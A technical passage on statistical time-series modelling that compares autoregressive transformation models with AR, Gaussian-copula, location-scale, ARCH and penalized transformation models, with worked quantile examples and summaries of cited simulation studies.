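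Y_t = −(a/b)(1 − Σ ρ_j) + Σ ρ_j Y_{t-j} + Z_t/b.

This is an AR(p) model with the same lag coefficients, intercept c = −(a/b)(1 − Σ ρ_j), scale σ = 1/b and errors from F_Z. With a normal base, it is the Gaussian AR(p) model. Conversely, any AR(p) model whose coefficients do not sum to 1 can be written in this form with b = 1/σ and a = −c/(σ(1 − Σ ρ_j)), so the two models differ only in how they are parameterized. If the coefficients sum to 1, as in a random walk, the parameter a drops out of the equation, so a drift needs a constant in r(x).

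As a check, take Y_t = 1 + 0.6Y_{t-1} + 2Z_t. Here b = 1/2 and a = −1/(2 × 0.4) = −1.25, so

h(y) = −1.25 + y/2 and ρ = 0.6.

After a value of 5, h(5) = 1.25 and m = 0.75. Solving −1.25 + y/2 = 0.75 gives a median of 4, which equals 1 + 0.6 × 5. The function h is zero at 2.5, the long-run mean of the series. On the interval from −5 to 10, the two Bernstein coefficients are −3.75 and 3.75.

The lag coefficients carry over unchanged between the AT(p) and AR models, apart from the sign convention. The printed proof by Rügamer and colleagues makes them appear to need rescaling because it gives the slope of the lag terms as ϑ_1 instead of ϑ_1 − ϑ_0.

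In theory, then, the two models should give identical maximum likelihood estimates, but in practice the software can make them differ. Rügamer and colleagues simulated AR processes and fitted both models to them 100 times. With one lag and 200 observations, the mean squared error of the coefficient was 0.0054 for standard AR software and 0.0073 for the AT model. With 5,000 observations, the errors were 0.00019 and 0.0006. The AT estimate also converged, but its error was about three times as large, so AR software is the better choice when only an AR model is needed. The likely cause of the larger error is the training procedure, which held back 10% of the data and stopped before reaching the exact maximum.

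### A logarithm ties the spread to the centre

A curved h takes the model beyond AR. With h(y) = 2 log y, ρ = 0.6 and a normal base, the model is

2 log Y_t = 0.6 × 2 log Y_{t-1} + Z_t, or Y_t = Y_{t-1}^0.6 × exp(Z_t/2).

A power of the previous value now multiplies the error. The α-quantile of the next value is y_{t-1}^0.6 × exp(Φ⁻¹(α)/2), which gives the forecasts in the table. The middle row shows the effect of a smaller coefficient.

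| Latest value | ρ | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 1.52 | 3.45 | 2.78 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.01 | 2.30 | 5.23 | 4.22 |

The median and the width of the interval are both 2.3 times as large after a value of 4 as after a value of 1. A single coefficient produces both changes, without a separate equation for the variance. A Gaussian AR model would shift the interval without widening it.

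The slope of h, here 2/y, links the forecast's median to its spread. The slope is smaller at higher values, so the same spread in Z_t covers a longer range of outcomes. If h instead became steeper near the top of the range, as it might for a reservoir that is almost full, forecasts would narrow as the level rose. But once h is set, the median determines the interval. In the example, any history that leads to a median of 2.30 also leads to an interval from 1.01 to 5.23, whether the series was calm or turbulent.

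The AT(p) model is meant for series whose right transformation is unknown. An analyst who knew it was the logarithm could take logs and fit an ordinary AR model. Rügamer and colleagues tested the AT model by simulating AR processes and giving it only the exponentials of the values, so that it had to learn the logarithm, with M = 30. The benchmark was an AR model fitted to the original values. With four lags, the mean squared error of the coefficients was 0.0065 for the AT model and 0.0046 for the benchmark at 200 observations, and 0.0018 and 0.0013 at 800. With one lag and 800 observations, the errors were almost equal, at 0.0026 and 0.0027. Having to learn the transformation therefore made the estimates only slightly less accurate. The test was favourable to the AT model, though, because there was a transformation that made the series exactly autoregressive.

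### The same model written as a copula

With a normal base distribution, the transformed series W_t = h(Y_t) is a Gaussian AR(p) process, so any non-normality in Y_t comes from h. Copulas formalise this separation between the Gaussian process and the transformation.

Suppose the series is stationary, meaning its joint distributions do not change over time (for p = 1 this requires |ρ| < 1), and let G be the long-run distribution function of Y_t. Then U_t = G(Y_t) is the rank of Y_t among all the values the series takes, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The joint distribution of the ranks at different times is the copula of the series. It describes how the values depend on each other, but not how the individual values are distributed. An increasing transformation does not change the ranks, so Y_t has the same copula as W_t, which is a Gaussian copula (the copula of a multivariate normal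 distribution).

For p = 1, W_t has mean 0 and variance 1/(1 − ρ²) in the long run. Therefore

G(y) = Φ(√(1 − ρ²) h(y)) and h(y) = Φ⁻¹(G(y))/√(1 − ρ²).

So h determines the long-run distribution, and ρ determines the copula. In the log example, √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so G(y) = Φ(1.6 log y), which is a log-normal distribution with median 1.

Econometricians knew this model well before the name AT(p) existed. Chen and Fan (2004), in *Estimation of Copula-Based Semiparametric Time Series Models*, studied first-order Markov series that combine a parametric copula with an unspecified long-run distribution. Their first example is

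Φ⁻¹(G(Y_t)) = αΦ⁻¹(G(Y_{t-1})) + ε_t,

where ε_t is normal with variance 1 − α². Dividing by √(1 − α²) turns this into the AT(1) model with a normal base and ρ = α. The working paper became a 2006 article in the *Journal of Econometrics*, and it also describes such models as regression transformation models. Rügamer and colleagues present their work as the first to adapt transformation models to time series. For the AT(1) model with a normal base, that claim is too strong. What they add is the extension to several lags, covariates and other base distributions, with a parametric h that maximum likelihood estimates together with the lag coefficients. They do discuss copulas, after an anonymous reviewer pointed out the connection.

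The copula view also gives a better reason for transforming the outcome and its lags alike. In a stationary series Y_t and Y_{t-1} have the same distribution G, so the same function Φ⁻¹ ∘ G makes both of them normal. If the copula is Gaussian, the shared transformation follows from stationarity, and nobody has to assume it. With other copulas it need not follow. Chen and Fan also consider the wider class

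Λ_1(Y_t) = Λ_2(Y_{t-1}) + σ(Y_{t-1}) e_t,

in which the outcome and the lag have different transformations and the past can also change the size of the error. The AT(1) model is the case Λ_2 = ρΛ_1 with constant σ.

### Extremes that do not cluster in the limit

If the series has just exceeded a high quantile of its long-run distribution, the Gaussian copula determines the probability that it will exceed the same quantile at the next step, and no choice of h can change that probability. With ρ = 0.6, the probabilities are as follows.

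| Quantile | If values were independent | AT(1), normal base, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.09 |

For every ρ below 1, the probability falls towards zero as the quantile rises. Its limit is the coefficient of upper tail dependence, and a limit of zero means that the most extreme values tend to occur in isolation.

The extremal index θ measures the same thing for a whole series. The maximum of n values behaves like the maximum of θn independent ones, so θ = 1 means that extremes do not cluster in the limit. According to *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021), θ equals 1 for any stationary Gaussian series whose autocovariance at lag k shrinks faster than 1/log k. This includes every stationary Gaussian AR(p) process, whose autocovariances shrink exponentially. In *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence*, Herrmann, Hofert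 and Nešlehová (2024) extend the result to transformed series. They give a Gaussian AR(1) process an arbitrary continuous long-run distribution, which leaves the copula unchanged. If the maxima of independent draws from that distribution have a limiting distribution, the maxima of the series have the same one. *On extremes for Gaussian subordination* (2025) adds that the extremes of two Gaussian variables remain independent under practically any transformation, increasing or not.

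Heavy tails therefore do not make large values cluster. Chen and Fan simulated a series with a Gaussian copula, α = 0.5 and a long-run Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has very heavy tails. The series contained large values, but they did not appear in clusters.

A different base distribution does not either, as a short argument for p = 1 shows. F_Z has a log-concave density, and so does W_t, because it is a sum of independent variables with log-concave densities. Both therefore have tails no heavier than exponential, so when W_t exceeds a high threshold w, it does so only by a moderate amount. To exceed w again at the next step, the series needs an error of roughly (1 − ρ)w or more, and the probability of such an error vanishes as w grows.

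Despite this limit, exceedances are still dependent at ordinary thresholds. With ρ = 0.6, a second exceedance of the 99% quantile is nineteen times as likely as it would be under independence. A daily series exceeds its 99.9% quantile about once in three years. The weakness matters most when estimating the probability of several record-breaking days in a row, and it adds to the model's difficulty with volatility clustering.

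Other copulas let extremes cluster. Chen, Wu and Yi (2009) study three in *Efficient estimation of copula-based semiparametric Markov models*. The Clayton copula clusters low extremes, the Gumbel copula high ones, and the Student t copula both. For a t copula with three degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.6, the probability of a second exceedance tends to 0.37 instead of zero. Chen and colleagues consider such models much more relevant to financial risk management than those without tail dependence. They also prove that this clustering does not imply long memory. A simulated series may look highly persistent, but its dependence on the distant past dies out exponentially. *Some Aspects of Modeling Dependence in Copula-based Markov chains* (2011) extends this result to weighted averages of the three copulas, which let an analyst give the two tails different behaviour.

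This flexibility requires the analyst to choose a copula family, and the model no longer has a regression on the transformed scale with one readable coefficient per lag. Chen and Fan first estimate G by the empirical distribution function and then fit the copula to the resulting ranks. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, this two-step method was severely biased when tail dependence was strong. Their alternative, which estimates G and the copula jointly using a flexible density for the long-run distribution, had much smaller biases and variances.

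### Forecasting several steps ahead

Rügamer and colleagues test only one-step forecasts and describe longer horizons as a challenge for future research. They write that classical methods replace each missing lag with an estimate such as its mean. The mean can be a poor choice for an ATM. In one of their simulated examples, the predictive distribution has peaks near −2 and 2, and its mean lies between them, where the density is low. A sensible method would also have to account for the uncertainty that each further step adds.

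But a forecaster does not need to plug in any value, because the one-step distribution determines all the later ones. With a normal base they have a closed form. Take p = 1 and apply the model repeatedly on the transformed scale:

W_{t+2} = ρW_{t+1} + Z_{t+2} = ρ²W_t + ρZ_{t+1} + Z_{t+2},

and in general

W_{t+k} = ρ^k W_t + Z_{t+k} + ρZ_{t+k-1} + … + ρ^{k-1} Z_{t+1}.

A sum of independent normal variables is normal, so W_{t+k} is normal given the past, with mean m_k = ρ^k h(y_t) and variance s_k² = 1 + ρ² + … + ρ^{2(k-1)} = (1 − ρ^{2k})/(1 − ρ²). Because h is increasing,

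P(Y_{t+k} ≤ y | past) = Φ((h(y) − m_k)/s_k),

and the α-quantile is h⁻¹(m_k + s_k Φ⁻¹(α)).

With more lags, the formula stays the same, and m_k and s_k come from two recursions. The means follow m_k = Σ ρ_j m_{k-j}, starting from the transformed values of the latest p observations. The variance is s_k² = ψ_0² + … + ψ_{k-1}², where ψ_0 = 1, ψ_i = Σ ρ_j ψ_{i-j} for i ≥ 1, and terms with a negative index are zero. A covariate shift adds −r(x_{t+k}) to the recursion for the means.

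In the log example, the last observed value is 4, and h(4) = 2.77. Two steps ahead, m_2 = 0.36 × 2.77 = 1.00 and s_2 = √1.36 = 1.17. The table gives the quantiles for this and other horizons.

| Steps ahead | s_k | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.30 | 5.23 | 4.22 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.63 | 1.65 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 1.11 | 3.10 | 2.70 |
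| Long run | 1.25 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.44 |

On the transformed scale, uncertainty grows with the horizon, as it does in any stationary AR(1) model with a nonzero coefficient. On the original scale, the interval narrows after a high value because the series is likely to fall back to a level where h is steeper and outcomes vary less. After a value of 1, the series is likely to rise to a level where h is flatter and outcomes vary more, so the width grows from 1.84 to the same 2.44.

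In the same example, if the forecaster replaces the missing value with its median of 2.30, the two-step median is still correct, but the 90% interval runs from 0.72 to 3.75 and contains the outcome only 84% of the time. Plugging in the mean, 2.60, also shifts the two-step median from 1.65 to 1.78.

With other base distributions there is usually no closed form, since a weighted sum of, say, logistic variables is not logistic. Simulation then takes its place:

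1. Transform the latest p observations with h.
2. Draw Z from F_Z and compute the next transformed value, W_{t+1} = Σ ρ_j W_{t+1-j} − r(x_{t+1}) + Z.
3. Treat this value as the newest lag and repeat until the horizon.
4. Turn the simulated values back into outcomes with h⁻¹.
5. Repeat the whole procedure, for instance 10,000 times, and read off the quantiles at each horizon.

For a nonlinear ATM, the lag function g replaces the weighted sum in step 2. The recursion stays on the transformed scale, so h only needs to be inverted numerically at the end. The probability of exceeding a threshold c can be estimated without inversion, as the share of paths in which W_{t+k} exceeds h(c). With 10,000 paths, the simulation error of a probability near 5% is about 0.2 percentage points. The simulation can also handle distributions with two peaks, because some paths follow one peak and some the other.

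Both methods assume that an observation has the same transformed value W_t when it is the outcome and when it later serves as a lag. This is true if h is constant over time, or if each observation keeps the transformation of its own date. If the current month's h applies to all lags, the simulation has to convert every lagged value back to the original scale and transform it again at each step, and the closed form no longer applies.

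Simulated paths also preserve the dependence between horizons, which separate forecasts for each horizon omit. With a normal base, the future values have a Gaussian copula given the past. In the log example, the correlation between W_{t+1} and W_{t+2} is 0.6/1.17 = 0.51. The probability that both future values exceed their own 95% quantiles is therefore about 1.3%, five times the 0.25% under independence.

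Dependence between horizons matters for any quantity that combines several of them, such as total demand over a week. In *Density forecast transformations*, Mogliani and Odendahl (2024) calculated that, for the sum of the next twelve values of a Gaussian AR(1) process with ρ = 0.6, accounting for this dependence improved the CRPS by about 7% and scores that emphasise the tails by 15 to 18%. For forecasts made separately for each horizon, they propose adding the dependence through a Gaussian copula estimated from past PIT values. An AT(p) model does not require this step because its paths already include the dependence.

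One of the concerns that Rügamer and colleagues raise, parameter uncertainty, remains. The formulas treat h and the ρ_j as known, but errors in their estimates affect the forecast at every horizon. If h is correct and ρ is estimated as 0.5 or 0.7 instead of 0.6, the long-run 95% quantile in the log example is 2.58 or 3.16 instead of 2.80. A forecaster can include this uncertainty by drawing a new set of parameters from their estimated sampling distribution for each simulated path and keeping it fixed along that path. However, simulation cannot correct a wrong model, and a small error in the one-step distribution can grow as the recursion repeats it. Calendar covariates are known years ahead, but a demand model that uses temperature also needs a temperature forecast, which adds its own uncertainty.

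## What each model can represent: transformation against location-scale

A location-scale model is also a transformation model. Its predictive distribution function is F_ε((y − μ_t)/σ_t), so with F_ε as the base distribution the transformation is

h(y | past) = (y − μ_t)/σ_t.

The location-scale transformation is a straight line in y, and the past changes both its slope and its height. A Bernstein polynomial with M = 1 can represent this line if both coefficients depend on the past. In the AT(p) model, the transformation h(y) − m_t can have any increasing shape, but the past can only move it up or down.

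### Bending before or after moving

Quantiles show the difference even when F_ε is not the base distribution. Let e_α be the α-quantile of ε_t and z_α that of F_Z. The α-quantile of the next value is then

- μ_t + σ_t e_α in a location-scale model, and
- h⁻¹(m_t + z_α) in a shift transformation model.

A location-scale model shifts and rescales a distribution of fixed shape. A shift model shifts the base distribution and then applies a nonlinear transformation, so the change in shape depends on the distribution's location after the shift.

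Each model restricts how the forecast distribution can change with the history. In a location-scale model, the distance from the median to the 95% quantile, divided by the distance from the 5% quantile to the median, is the same after every history, because μ_t cancels in the distances and σ_t cancels in the ratio. In a shift model, the distances themselves are the same after every history, but only on the transformed scale. With enough data, an analyst can check both restrictions by estimating quantiles separately after different kinds of history.

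An advantage of the location-scale model's fixed shape is that the analyst can pool all the standardised residuals to estimate their common distribution. Neumeyer, Noh and Van Keilegom (2018), in *Heteroscedastic semiparametric transformation models*, point out that for independent data the error in this estimate shrinks at the rate 1/√n, even if μ and σ are unspecified smooth functions of the covariates. If a test shows that the errors still depend on the covariates, they suggest transforming the outcome first.

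### Where the two models coincide

Some models belong to both classes. To find them, write u for h⁻¹ and η for the shift m_t, so that the next value is u(η + Z). A location-scale model gives the same predictive distributions if, for every η in some interval and every z,

u(η + z) = μ(η) + σ(η) g(z),

where g is the increasing function that turns quantiles of F_Z into quantiles of ε. Differentiating with respect to z removes the location:

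u′(η + z) = σ(η) g′(z).

Adding a constant to h moves the origin of η, so the interval can include η = 0. There the equation reads u′(z) = σ(0) g′(z), and substituting this for g′ gives

u′(η + z) = B(η) u′(z), with B(η) = σ(η)/σ(0).

A step of length η along the curve u thus multiplies its slope by the same factor wherever the step begins. If u is twice differentiable, differentiating with respect to η at η = 0 turns this into

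u″(z) = k u′(z), with k = B′(0),

whose increasing solutions have the slope u′(z) = c exp(kz) with c > 0. This leaves two possibilities.

If k = 0, then u(z) = d + cz and h(y) = (y − d)/c, so the transformation is a straight line and the scale is constant. If the lags also enter linearly, the model is an ordinary AR model.

If k is not zero, then u(z) = d + (c/k) exp(kz) and

h(y) = (1/k) log(k(y − d)/c).

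This is a shifted logarithm. The outcome has a lower bound at d if k is positive and an upper bound there if k is negative. Its spread is proportional to the distance between the centre and the bound.

The earlier example with h(y) = 2 log y has k = c = ½ and d = 0, so it belongs to both classes. Its equation, Y_t = Y_{t-1}^0.6 × exp(Z_t/2), is a location-scale model with μ_t = 0, σ_t = Y_{t-1}^0.6 and log-normal errors. The derivation does not depend on F_Z, so choosing a different base distribution does not enlarge the overlap between the classes.

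### A shift can change the shape

Outside these two cases, a shift changes the distribution's shape as well as its position and width. For example, if the outcome is the share of a reservoir's capacity in use, which lies between 0 and 1, the transformation could be the logit h(y) = log(y/(1 − y)), with a normal base.

| Shift | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Upper distance ÷ lower distance |
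|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.32 |

The forecast is symmetric when the reservoir is half full but becomes skewed when it is nearly full, because the level can then fall much further than it can rise. This skew requires no extra parameter.

A location-scale model that is correct at the half-full level has to keep the ratio at 1. If it had the right median and interval width for the nearly full reservoir, its 90% interval would run from 0.69 to 1.07, and the upper end would exceed the reservoir's capacity. A smaller σ_t can bring the upper end down to 1, but it raises the lower end to 0.76, above the correct 0.59. A single shift can therefore do better than a separate location and scale when the outcome has natural bounds.

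### Distribution functions that never cross

But the distribution functions of a single-shift model never cross, so all its quantiles move in the same direction, and a forecast cannot become wider at both ends.

Location-scale distributions with different scales do cross. F_ε((y − μ_1)/σ_1) and F_ε((y − μ_2)/σ_2) are equal at

y* = (μ_1σ_2 − μ_2σ_1)/(σ_2 − σ_1).

If outcomes can take any real value, no shift model can reproduce a location-scale model whose scale changes. A shift model based on the logarithm can, because its outcomes have a bound d and their spread is proportional to the distance from it. Substituting μ_i = d + aσ_i, for any constant a, gives y* = d, so the curves would cross at the bound, beyond which no outcomes occur.

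*Identification in a Fully Nonparametric Transformation Model with Heteroscedasticity* (Kloodt, 2020) reaches the same conclusion for the broader model h(Y) = g(X) + σ(X)ε, where X denotes the covariates. If the conditional density of Y is positive on the whole real line, a version with constant σ and one with changing σ cannot both be true. A small change in a covariate moves the distribution function in the same direction at every y when σ is constant, but raises it at some values of y and lowers it at others when σ changes.

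Kloodt also proves that, under smoothness conditions, the joint distribution of Y and X determines h, g and σ up to a linear rescaling when σ changes. *Estimation of the Transformation Function in Fully Nonparametric Transformation Models with Heteroscedasticity* (2020) builds estimators of h on this result. For positive outcomes, the decomposition can be ambiguous. In the logarithmic example, every positive power of Y_t also follows a pure scale model, so we cannot determine the right power from any amount of data.

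The clearest case outside the reach of shift models is symmetric ARCH. Let

Y_t = σ_t ε_t, with σ_t² = 0.5 + 0.5 Y_{t-1}²,

and let ε_t be standard normal. The median of the next value is zero after every history. In a shift model the median is h⁻¹(m_t + z_0.5), so a constant median forces m_t to be constant, and with it the entire forecast. More lags, a larger M or a neural network as the lag function do not help, because the past still enters through one number and the median already determines it.

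Under this ARCH model, the correct 90% interval is ±1.16 after a value of 0 and ±3.68 after a value of 3. A constant interval of ±1.645, the 90% interval for a normal distribution with the long-run variance of 1, contains 98% of the outcomes after a 0 and only 54% after a 3.

The usual diagnostic plots can miss this failure. If the forecaster issues the long-run distribution at every step, the PIT histogram is flat. Rügamer and colleagues recommend an autocorrelation plot of the transformed residuals to check that they are independent. For symmetric ARCH this plot also shows no autocorrelation, because yesterday's value does not help predict the sign of today's. The dependence appears only in the size of the residuals, so the analyst should also plot the autocorrelation of their squares.

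The counterexample matters most for financial returns, where the centre hardly changes and the spread changes a lot. It matters less for river flow or electricity demand if high levels and large errors occur together. An observed covariate can also supply the missing information. For example, if an index of market volatility enters the coefficients ϑ(x), the model can widen its forecasts around a fixed centre.

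### Past values can reshape h

The most direct remedy is to let the past values themselves change ϑ. Symmetric ARCH is a counterexample to the objection by Rügamer and colleagues that this conflicts with the Markov assumption. Written as a transformation, it is

h(y | y_{t-1}) = y/√(0.5 + 0.5 y_{t-1}²).

On the interval from −10 to 10, the two Bernstein coefficients are ±14.14 when the previous value is 0 and ±4.47 when it is 3. They depend only on the previous value, so the series is Markov of order 1 even though that value changes the shape of h.

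The Markov order rises only if each lag keeps a transformation that depends on its own past, in which case it rises from p to 2p. Similarly, a classical AR(1) model with ARCH(1) errors is Markov of order 2, because yesterday's error depends on the value of the day before. Leaving the lags untransformed, or applying the current transformation to all of them, keeps the order at p.

There are better reasons to be cautious about a lag-dependent shape. It adds many coefficients, and it requires the ϑ's to stay in increasing order after every possible history. An effect that is linear in an unbounded lag will break that order at large enough values, unless it changes all the ϑ's equally, in which case it is only a shift. ARCH avoids this problem by squaring the lag and adding a positive constant. A lag-dependent shape also has no closed form for forecasts several steps ahead, although simulation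 still works, and the stationarity conditions for AR models no longer apply.

### Two peaks from an ordinary autoregression

The opening illustration in the paper by Rügamer and colleagues shows a forecast with two peaks beside single-peaked forecasts from other methods. They simulated 1,000 steps of data, starting at zero. At each step they drew x_t, either −2 or 2 with equal probability, and then drew Y_t from a normal distribution with mean 0.1Y_{t-1} + x_t and variance 1. None of the models could observe x_t.

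Without x_t, the process is

Y_t = 0.1Y_{t-1} + ε_t,

where ε_t is normal around −2 half the time and normal around 2 the other half. This is an AR(1) model with two-peaked errors. The past changes only the location, and the scale is constant. A location model with a flexible error distribution therefore fits the process exactly, and the illustration is evidence against normal errors, not against the location-scale form.

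The errors have variance 5, so a Gaussian AR(1) model with the correct mean and variance has an expected log score of −2.22, compared with about −2.05 for the true distribution. Maximizing a Gaussian likelihood would still estimate the coefficient 0.1 consistently, but the forecast density would peak near the middle, where few outcomes fall.

The AT(1) model, by contrast, cannot represent this process. Outcomes can take any real value, so by the overlap derivation h would have to be a straight line and the density of F_Z would need two peaks. The permitted base distributions all have log-concave densities, which have only one peak.

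With a normal base, h can be chosen to give the exact distribution after a value of 0, but no shift then gives the exact distribution after a value of 2. The true median there is 0.20 and the true 75% quantile is 2.20, since both peaks have moved right by 0.2. A shift of 0.028 gives the correct median but puts the 75% quantile at 2.04. A shift of 0.131 corrects that quantile but puts the median at 0.76. A shift mainly transfers probability from the left peak to the right one, whereas the true process moves both peaks and keeps their weights fixed.

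With a lag coefficient of only 0.1, the error is small, so an AT(1) forecast can look right in a plot. A larger coefficient would move the peaks further and increase the error.

### Adding a scale to the transformation

Before transformation models were combined with location-scale models, the standard way to model more than location and scale was generalised additive models for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS), which Rigby and Stasinopoulos introduced in 2005. The analyst picks a parametric family of distributions, usually with no more than four parameters, and gives each parameter its own regression on the covariates. With the normal family, this gives a Gaussian location-scale model. Families with parameters for skewness and tail weight also let the shape change with the covariates, but only among the shapes in the chosen family.

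Siegfried, Kook and Hothorn (2022), in *Distribution-Free Location-Scale Regression*, replace the parametric family with an estimated transformation. Their model is

P(Y ≤ y | x) = F_Z(h(y)/σ(x) − μ(x)).

The covariates now change both the slope and the height of the transformation, so distribution functions can cross. If h were linear and σ depended on past values, the model would include symmetric ARCH. A curved h would combine changing volatility with an unusual distribution shape. But the model still only shifts and rescales the transformed variable, so it cannot represent the two-peaked autoregression either. Representing that process would again require h to satisfy the equation from the overlap derivation.

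Siegfried and colleagues compared blood loss after 676 vaginal deliveries and 632 caesarean sections. A model with a separate transformation for each group had 32 parameters, and one with a common transformation, one location effect and one scale effect had 18. The two fits were practically identical, so the location and scale effects were enough to describe how the groups differed. The estimated distribution functions cross at about 1,000 ml, which a model with only a shift could not have reproduced.

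They also refitted a standard growth chart for the head circumference of Dutch boys, using two smooth functions of age instead of the four in the usual GAMLSS. The GAMLSS had a slightly higher in-sample log-likelihood, but the quantile curves were hardly distinguishable for boys older than two and a half.

Their analysis of road accidents with deer in Bavaria is the closest to time-series forecasting. It covers 341,655 collisions over 3,652 days from 2002 to 2011. When the model included only a shift, days with a high median count also had a wide distribution. Adding a seasonal scale effect removed this link and made the distribution narrower. The link between median and spread was therefore an artifact of the shift-only model.

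Whether a suitable transformation exists can be tested. Neumeyer and colleagues choose a parametric family of transformations, such as the Box–Cox powers, and test whether any member gives a location-scale model whose errors are independent of the covariates. A rejection rules out only that family, so a transformation outside it might still work. They develop the test for independent observations, and applying it to a time series would require further theory.

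### Separate effects on mean, standard deviation and shape

Brachem and Kneib combine the parts in the other order. In their penalized transformation model,

Y = μ(x) + σ(x) R, with R = h⁻¹(Z | x),

and they standardise R to have mean 0 and variance 1 at every x. So μ(x) is exactly the conditional mean of the outcome and σ(x) its conditional standard deviation, while h controls only the remaining shape. A penalty pulls that shape towards the normal distribution unless the data support something else.

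If h does not depend on x, the result is a location-scale model with an estimated error distribution. This fixed-shape version, with μ = 0.1Y_{t-1}, could closely approximate the two-peaked autoregression. The conditional-shape version also lets covariates turn a skewed distribution into a two-peaked one without changing the mean or standard deviation.

Brachem and Kneib tested the conditional-shape and fixed-shape models alongside a Gaussian model on simulated samples of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 observations, with 100 repetitions each. When the errors were normal, all three performed almost identically, so the unused flexibility did little harm. When the shape changed from skewed to two-peaked depending on a covariate, the conditional-shape model was closest to the true distribution at every sample size. With 500 observations, however, it smoothed a narrow second peak into a shoulder.

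A harder simulation drew outcomes from a mixture of four normal distributions that none of the transformation models could represent exactly. With 500 observations, all models did about equally well. As the sample grew, the fixed-shape and Gaussian models stopped improving, while the conditional-shape model caught up with a flexible Bayesian mixture model. But every model's 90% credible intervals covered the true distribution function far less than 90% of the time.

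Their largest application covers 1,182,514 daily mean temperatures from 164 German weather stations between 2006 and 2025. The table gives the fitted 1%, 50% and 99% quantiles in °C for a summer day and a winter day. Each ratio is the distance from the median to the 99% quantile divided by the distance from the median to the 1% quantile.

| Model | Meppen, 15 July | Ratio | Munich, 15 January | Ratio |
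|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian location-scale | 10.69 / 18.14 / 25.59 | 1.00 | −9.91 / −0.08 / 9.75 | 1.00 |
| Fixed shape | 11.00 / 18.29 / 25.66 | 1.01 | −9.54 / 0.05 / 9.73 | 1.01 |
| Conditional shape | 12.03 / 17.95 / 27.01 | 1.53 | −13.30 / 0.09 / 9.22 | 0.68 |

The medians hardly differ between the models. In summer, temperatures extend further above the median than below it, and in winter they extend further below. A model with a fixed shape averages these opposite asymmetries, so its distribution is almost symmetric on both days. For Munich in January, its 1% quantile is nearly four degrees higher than the conditional-shape model's.

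A shift model could match these six quantiles with one curved h, because the two days occupy different parts of the temperature scale, but it would fail at other times of year. Brachem and Kneib estimate that the seasonal spread is smallest in late September, so a spring day with a similar median at the same station has a wider distribution than a late-September day. A pure shift model would give those two days nearly the same forecast.

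The estimated leave-one-out deviances that Brachem and Kneib report show how much the extra shape improves the forecast distribution overall. A deviance here is −2 times a sum of log scores, so subtracting the Gaussian model's deviance from another model's and dividing by −2 and by the number of observations gives the average gain in log score over the Gaussian model. Brachem and Kneib's second application uses 13,425 measurements of electrical conductivity in Norwegian rivers and lakes.

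| Data | Gain from a fixed non-normal shape | Gain from a conditional shape |
|---|---|---|
| German temperature | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Norwegian water, without site effects | 0.065 | 0.270 |
| Norwegian water, with site effects | 0.047 | 0.053 |

For temperature, the average gain is small, even though some extreme quantiles move by several degrees. In the Norwegian data, giving each monitoring site its own effect on location and scale improved the Gaussian model by 1.31 per observation, almost five times the gain from a conditional shape without site effects. With site effects included, letting the shape vary improved on the fixed-shape model by only about 0.005. The leave-one-out approximation produced warnings, so even the ranking of those two models is uncertain.

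Much of the apparent shape had come from pooling different sites. In the Glomma district, about 38% of the measurements came from one river, the Alna, mostly from a single site in Oslo, and the pooled distribution had several peaks. Once the model included site effects, most of the estimated shapes had one peak. Not observing x_t in the two-peaked autoregression has a similar effect, since the distribution at each step would be normal if x_t were known. Checking for a missing lag, season or group effect on the centre is therefore worthwhile before estimating a complicated shape for a time series.

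### Neither combined model describes serial dependence yet

Both combined models come from regression, and neither includes past values of the outcome. The deer model uses the year, the weekday and the season, but not the previous day's collisions. The temperature model uses no recent weather, and Brachem and Kneib state that it does not forecast a specific future day. The temperature model's likelihood treats the observations as independent given the covariates. Since warm days tend to follow warm days, the reported standard errors of the deviances are probably too small. Predicting a left-out day while its neighbours remain in the data is also easier than forecasting.

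The extension to time series is simple in principle, because lags can be covariates and the Markov factorisation then justifies the same product of densities. A penalized transformation model with an autoregressive μ_t and an ARCH-type σ_t would be a location-scale time-series model with an estimated and possibly changing error distribution. But the papers do not establish when such a process is stationary or how well its parameters can be estimated from dependent data.

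### What the coefficients mean

The models also differ in how easy they are to interpret. In a location-scale model with standardised errors, μ_t is the mean in the units of the data and σ_t is the standard deviation. If the coefficient on yesterday's value is 0.6, a one-unit increase in that value raises today's mean by 0.6.

In an AT(1) model, the same coefficient applies on the transformed scale. One more unit yesterday changes the median by approximately

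ρ h′(y_{t-1})/h′(median).

With h(y) = 2 log y and ρ = 0.6, the slope of the median forecast with respect to yesterday's value is 0.60 when that value is 1 and 0.34 when it is 4. The effect is still simple to interpret for the logarithm, since a one per cent increase in yesterday's value raises the median by about 0.6 per cent. A general Bernstein polynomial has no such simple interpretation, so the analyst has to plot the forecast quantiles against the lag. A logistic base distribution helps a little, because the analyst can then read the shift as a change in log-odds.

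Adding a scale term can make even this interpretation invalid. Siegfried and colleagues therefore advise leaving the variables of main interest out of σ(x). In the deer model, the year affects only the location, so its effect remains a hazard ratio common to all days of the year. From 2002 to 2003 this ratio was 0.66, which in their convention means more collisions. For variables that affect both terms, they suggest using the probability that a random outcome from one group is smaller than one from the other. For blood loss, this gives a 71% chance that a woman with a vaginal delivery loses less than a woman with a caesarean section.

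The penalized transformation model keeps the simple meaning of the mean and standard deviation. Its shape effects are harder to interpret because they add up on the scale of the spline's parameters, not the density. Brachem and Kneib show these effects as plots of standardised densities and quantiles.

The table below compares the models. The subscript t stands for both past values and covariates. The location-scale transformation model is by Siegfried and colleagues, and the penalized transformation model is by Brachem and Kneib.

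| Model | α-quantile | What can change over time | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(p) | μ_t + σ e_α | Centre | Constant spread and shape |
| Location-scale | μ_t + σ_t e_α | Centre and spread, separately | One shape at all times |
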